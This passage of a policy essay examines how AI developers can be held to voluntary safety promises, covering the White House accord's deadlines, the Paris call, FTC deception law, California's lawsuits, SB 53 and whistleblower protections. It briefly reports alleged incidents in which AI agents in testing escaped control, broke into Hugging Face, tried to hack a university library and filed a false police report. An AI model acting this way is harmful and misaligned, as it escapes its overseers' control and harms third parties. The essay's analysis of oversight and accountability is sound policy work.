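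Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic models below the frontier, which addresses the cost of testing but not Gomez's point about who writes the rules. A company that expects to reach the threshold in two years will have to follow standards it did not help draft. Besides publishing its drafts, the authority could give such companies votes and let rejected applicants appeal to someone the founders did not appoint. It should also keep its auditors' fees at a level that a company much smaller than Google can afford.

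The most serious objection is that a private authority could take the place of law. Senator Bernie Sanders said in September that the world needs "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". Amodei argued in June for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models, although his company is now helping to plan the private body. Officials who have told the companies to agree among themselves first can use that as an excuse to wait. If the authority then takes two years to write weak standards, the delay will have done more harm than the standards do good. In The Information's report, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum similarly complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating a new institution.

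A private body can also make law easier to write, because legislators could adopt tests that already work and make them compulsory. Hassabis described roughly this path, with voluntary sharing later becoming a condition of sale. OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, so it is not presenting the authority as a complete substitute for legislation.

The companies' lobbying will be better evidence of their intentions than their statements about the authority. If members support bills that would give the authority's standards legal force, they are probably treating it as a first step. If they start to cite their membership as a reason Congress need not act, Sanders's worry will have been justified.

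## Attach consequences to a broken promise

The three companies planning the Standards Authority have already made a promise whose first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026. They signed the White House accord of 29 September, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and after a meeting on 3 December the White House announced dates for particular steps. The dates let an outsider tell when a company is late. Whether the company then faces consequences depends on consumer law, a few new statutes, and its customers, insurers and investors.

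### The White House accord

The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces the text:

1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into systems.
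2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

As National Law Review points out, banks and listed companies already have similar arrangements, so there are plenty of examples to copy.

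Reuters listed the dates from the White House statement. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes the part about technical controls more fully in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The last two columns of the table are suggestions for a checker.

| Step | Due | Evidence that the company took it | What would only look like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | A dated decision that names the team's head and gives it the power to get problems fixed | A new name for an existing safety team |
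| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor confirms the contract, its date and the controls it covers | An announcement of talks, or a contract to test one model |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | A public list of controls, each with the models it covers and a completion date | A statement that the company takes controls seriously |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | A dated text with requirements that a team could fail | A set of principles, or the old safety framework under a new title |
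| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | Minutes showing who attended, which reports they read and what they decided | A full board meeting with AI on the agenda |

The companies will only "aim" to hold the committee meeting, so a company that misses that date has not strictly broken a promise. The controls themselves have no deadline, since only a plan for them is due in December.

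The dates are also in an odd order. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December, the auditor would start work before the company had to have any standards to audit against. The company's committee would meet a month later, but even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks to a few months. At their first meetings, committees will therefore probably approve plans and hear few findings, so a checker should ask when the second meeting will be.

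It is unclear whether the six companies will write one set of minimum standards or six. If each company writes its own, the standards will do little to set a common minimum.

Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before. A company may fairly count an existing team or committee if it has the right powers. OpenAI, for example, has presented its four outside assessors as supporting its commitments under the accord. Their agreements cover particular questions about alignment and monitoring, so OpenAI would still need to show who is checking its controls on biological and chemical threats.

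Outsiders may learn little about whether companies take these steps. National Law Review notes that the accord does not require companies to publish audit reports, sets no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise compliance. If a company is silent in January, a checker will have to mark most of the steps "not determinable". The roadmap is an exception because the companies agreed to announce it, so silence would mean "not kept". For the rest, a checker can write to each company in the first week of January and ask for the auditor's name, the date of the contract and the controls it covers, none of which is dangerous to publish.

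President Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to the Associated Press. A president can put a lot of pressure on a company, but that pressure may end with the presidency. In late 2024, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some of the 16 companies that had signed the earlier White House commitments explicitly said they would keep them under the next administration. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which left it unclear whether they would.

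### The Paris call

Six governments, ten companies and four non-profits signed the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), a Turkish report on the Canadian government's announcement, gives the full list. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are the only Frontier Model Forum members on it, so Amazon, Google and Meta are missing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris call and the White House accord.

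The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an endorser. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists Japan among the participants in the meeting, along with the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. Global News may have counted a participant as a signatory, or Japan may have endorsed the text separately. The list is still open to new names.

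ABC Color gives the fullest account of the pledges. Developers promised to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build ways to interrupt the models, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan to open secure channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

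The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News he had nothing against the text but said it would not work without regulators to follow it up.

The repository could help with that. Once it exists, anyone can look up which companies have filed results for which models, and a missing entry would be as easy to see as a missing advisory board. In this respect the Paris call is better than the White House accord, which has dates but will produce very little that outsiders can read. Since the signatories set no date for the repository, a checker could give them twelve months, until November 2027, before grading the promise.

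### Promises as statements to consumers

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may also break the law if it tells customers that it is keeping the commitment. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the policy on deception that the FTC adopted in 1983, it has to show three things:

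1. The company said, omitted or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

Suppose Company A states on its website, "We test every new model for hacking skill before release," then releases a model without testing it. The statement is false, and a reasonable reader would have believed it. It is harder to show that the statement was material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions. A bank that uses the model to write software would probably care about the tests, while a student who uses it to revise for exams might not. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but Company A could try to show that this one made no difference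 to its customers.

Whether the sentence is false also depends on the date. If Company A intended to run the tests when it wrote the sentence, the sentence was not false then, and later changing its mind is not in itself deception. But if the sentence is still on the website after the untested release, it is a false statement about the present. A checker should therefore save a copy of the page both before and after the release.

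Vague claims are largely safe from this law, since nobody could prove that "safety is at the heart of our work" is false.

Since the 1990s, the FTC has used this law against companies that broke their own privacy promises, even though no law had required most of those promises. The penalties for a first offence are often weak. The FTC usually obtains an order that tells the company to stop, and can seek heavy fines if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy claims in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of getting money back for consumers in court, though narrower ways remain. An order to be truthful in future does little to deter a company that earns a lot from an early release.

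On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry was under way before the companies signed the accord on 29 September, so it cannot have started as a way to enforce it. An inquiry also does not establish wrongdoing, and the FTC closes many without bringing a case.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the idea of enforcing the accord through the FTC because companies could choose their own methods and the government could still punish those that broke their promises. It also likes that companies could choose their own auditors, since this avoids government licensing. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to doubt that letting companies choose their auditors is an advantage.

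Cato's worries are more convincing. Nobody has said who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit, or which sanctions the government may use. Cato fears that these gaps give the executive wide latitude to punish companies it dislikes. That fear is plausible, since President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Deception law places one useful limit on such an agency, which must point to a particular statement and show that it was misleading.

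Deception law also affects what companies promise. A company that publishes nothing about its tests cannot mislead anyone about them, so lawyers may advise companies to publish less, or to write "may" instead of "will". Legislators can prevent this only by requiring companies to make certain statements.

### The California lawsuits

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), described OpenAI's testing as unsafe experiments whose consequences the public should not have to bear. OpenAI disputes the case, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations.

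The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its title page. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

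The first claim is partly about OpenAI's promises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that it actually left out safeguards that it uses in its public models, and that in the weeks before the break-in it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. By OpenAI's account, it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. A court will need to see exactly when and where OpenAI gave those assurances, and its records of oversight at the time.

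The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Bonta calls the attack foreseeable, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he cited nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. If this claim succeeds, a company could not protect itself by promising less. But courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld its use against companies that had promoted lead paint, while in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected its use against an opioid maker.

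Bonta referred to 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement once for every person who received it. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

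OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since. These are reasonable points about fairness and about what a court should order now, but they don't address the allegation that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

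Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other non-profits filed a separate lawsuit against more companies in November. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The non-profits allege that the companies' agents tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, among other things. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show since 2004 that they lost money or property themselves, and they cannot collect civil penalties. The four non-profits ask only for court orders.

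Other states have used consumer law against OpenAI over its product. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. The link to consumers is more direct here because the alleged deception concerns something people use every day, whereas few ChatGPT users will have read what OpenAI wrote about its research environment.

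A lawsuit also has an advantage over any voluntary review because courts can order a company to hand over logs, emails and messages, and can punish it for destroying them. If the California case reaches that stage, the state's lawyers may see more than any of OpenAI's assessors. The public may not see this evidence, because companies can ask judges to seal sensitive documents, and a settlement could end the case before a trial.

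Somebody who suffers a loss could also cite the accord in a lawsuit. Suppose Company A signed it, never hired an auditor, and its AI agent then shut down a clinic's computers. The clinic could sue for negligence and argue that a careful developer would have had an auditor. Cato suggests that courts could come to treat the accord as the industry's standard, even for companies that never signed it, though it warns that this would take time. American courts generally treat an industry's customs as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof, so a company that followed every step could still lose.

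### Laws that turn promises into duties

Legislators can require a company to make a promise and to keep it. California was the first state to do this for frontier developers, with SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models and sets stricter duties for those that could pose risks across society. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice as a recognised way to meet those duties.

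| Law | What the largest developers must publish | Who checks | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The Attorney General; no compulsory outside audit | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | An office in the state's financial regulator; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 1 January 2027 |
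| European Union, AI Act and code | A summary of training data; under the code, also summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed to deal with the risk | The European AI Office, which can test models; under the code, usually outside evaluators too | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 addresses broken promises most directly. It requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and follow it, and it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. If Company A skips the tests in its framework, California no longer has to show that customers cared about them.

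Company A can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement makes it harder to weaken the framework without outsiders noticing.

The size of the fines may matter more than the wording of the duties. If a new model earns Company A $10 million a day, it would earn back California's maximum fine for one violation in under two and a half hours. If the company's worldwide turnover is $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million, or 60 days of the model's income. The European AI Office would rarely impose the maximum, but the possibility of a fine that large gives a company's lawyers a strong argument for delaying release until the tests are done.

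The laws also set different deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The European code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so it is debatable whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would qualify. A checker who finds no report should first check whether the law required one.

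None of the American laws in the table requires an outside audit, so much of the checking falls to state officials. Jenner & Block reported in November 2025 that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The plan is sensible, but a few specialists cannot follow every release by every large developer.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill that would license outside organisations to judge safety frameworks, would fill part of this gap if Congress passed it, but as a bill it imposes no duties. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Anyone checking what it requires should read the text on the legislature's website, since summaries of such measures often describe earlier drafts.

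In signing the White House accord, the companies accepted that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. If Congress did so, it could add what the accord leaves out, such as qualifications for auditors and a duty to publish results. It could also override the state laws with something weaker. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the American rows of the table may go out of date.

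### Protection for people who report it

An employee will probably be the first to know that Company A skipped its tests. American law mostly protects employees who report lawbreaking, but breaking a voluntary commitment is often legal. An engineer who reports a broken commitment could therefore lose her job without having a good claim against the company.

SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so skipping the tests breaks the law, and she can report it to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The law bars developers from punishing covered employees for such reports or using a contract to stop employees from making them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report.

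SB 53's protections for employees who report problems have two large gaps. They cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a salesperson who reads an alarming message would have to rely on more general employment law. They also cover reports to officials and certain colleagues, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. An employee who tells an embedded assessor about the skipped tests may therefore have less protection than one who tells the Attorney General, although the assessor might understand the problem sooner.

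The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. The channels that governments planned in the Paris call could help elsewhere, but without legal protection they would mainly help people who can report anonymously. Staying anonymous is difficult when only six people knew about the tests.

### Buyers, insurers and investors

A large customer can refuse to buy from a company that has no audit, and the lost sale could cost the company more than a fine from California. There is some evidence that customers ask for audits, though usually on other subjects. Many businesses will not buy online software without a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses how well the supplier protects data, so AI companies get these reports too. Some, including Anthropic, also have certificates under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, but these don't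 show that a company ran the tests in its safety framework.

Governments could ask for more because they buy so much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a blueprint for a federal framework, hosted on OpenAI's website, that includes third-party audits and a "procurement gate". The gate would presumably keep companies that fail certain requirements from selling to the government. The institute criticizes the blueprint for reading as a list of obligations when its main requirements depend on steps that nobody has spelled out. For example, a government cannot insist on a good audit until someone defines what a good audit is.

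Government buyers sometimes want less restraint from AI companies. Cato mentions the dispute in which the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop limits on military uses of its models. Procurement conditions could require more restraint or less, depending on who writes them.

Insurers have so far been more interested in avoiding AI risks than in auditing them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers that use these clauses have no reason to inspect the risks they exclude. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company does combine audits with insurance, but its standard is for AI agents that businesses build and sell, so an audit against it would not show whether a frontier developer had kept its promise to test for biological risks.

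Investors have asked for disclosure. In 2024, about 37% of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed, although that is a high share for one that management opposed. It did not include a request for an audit. Shareholders have even less influence at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, because the founders control most of the votes.

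There is little evidence that any of these groups makes frontier developers submit to safety audits. This could change quickly after an expensive accident. Until then, a company that claims "our customers hold us accountable" should be able to name a contract that requires an audit.

### Consequences for the forum itself

Most of these routes lead to individual companies and leave out the body they formed together.

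| Route | Forum members it reaches | The Frontier Model Forum itself |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | No |
| Paris call | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | No |
| FTC deception law | All | Possibly |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | All, for business in the state | Possibly |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, EU AI Act | Those that develop large enough models | No, because it develops none |
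| Buyers and insurers | All, in principle | Hardly, because it has no product |
| Sources of money | Investors | Members, and donors to its fund |

Being a non-profit would not necessarily protect the Forum from the FTC. The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that the FTC could act against a non-profit dentists' association because it brought its members substantial economic benefits. The Forum's members might say they benefit too, since the Forum helps them detect copying of their models.

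Finding a consumer who was misled would be harder. The Forum clearly promised an advisory board, but nobody bought anything because of that promise. An official who trusted the Forum more because of it has a fair complaint, but probably not one that consumer law recognises. The non-profits that sued four of the Forum's members in November did not sue the Forum.

A body that issues certificates would be much more exposed to legal action. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of failing more than 1,000 times to carry out the yearly checks it had advertised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. If the Standards Authority certifies auditors but neglects its promised inspections, it could face a similar case, because companies and their customers would be relying on the certificates.

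American tax law already penalises tax-exempt organisations that refuse to provide a copy of their annual return. They can owe $20 a day, up to $10,000 for each return. The law covers only the information required on the form, but it entitles anyone who requests the Forum's second return to a copy.

Those who give the Forum money or authority are best placed to impose consequences on it. Its members could withhold dues, but they also run its board, so they would mostly be disciplining themselves. The donors who helped create the AI Safety Fund could ask for a full list of grants before giving again. Governments could stop treating the Forum as an expert adviser until it explains its missed promises. A congressional committee could ask its director what happened to the advisory board the next time he testifies. Because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, his answer would be more credible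 than a press release.

The Forum could also put its own money at stake. Each January, it would deposit $150,000 (5% of its reported revenue for its 2025 financial year) with a third party, along with a list of what it will deliver that year. An outside auditor would return the money in proportion to the promises kept, and the rest would go to a university that the Forum does not choose. The Forum might respond by promising only easy things, so the list should be public before the year begins, when outsiders can still object that it is too short.
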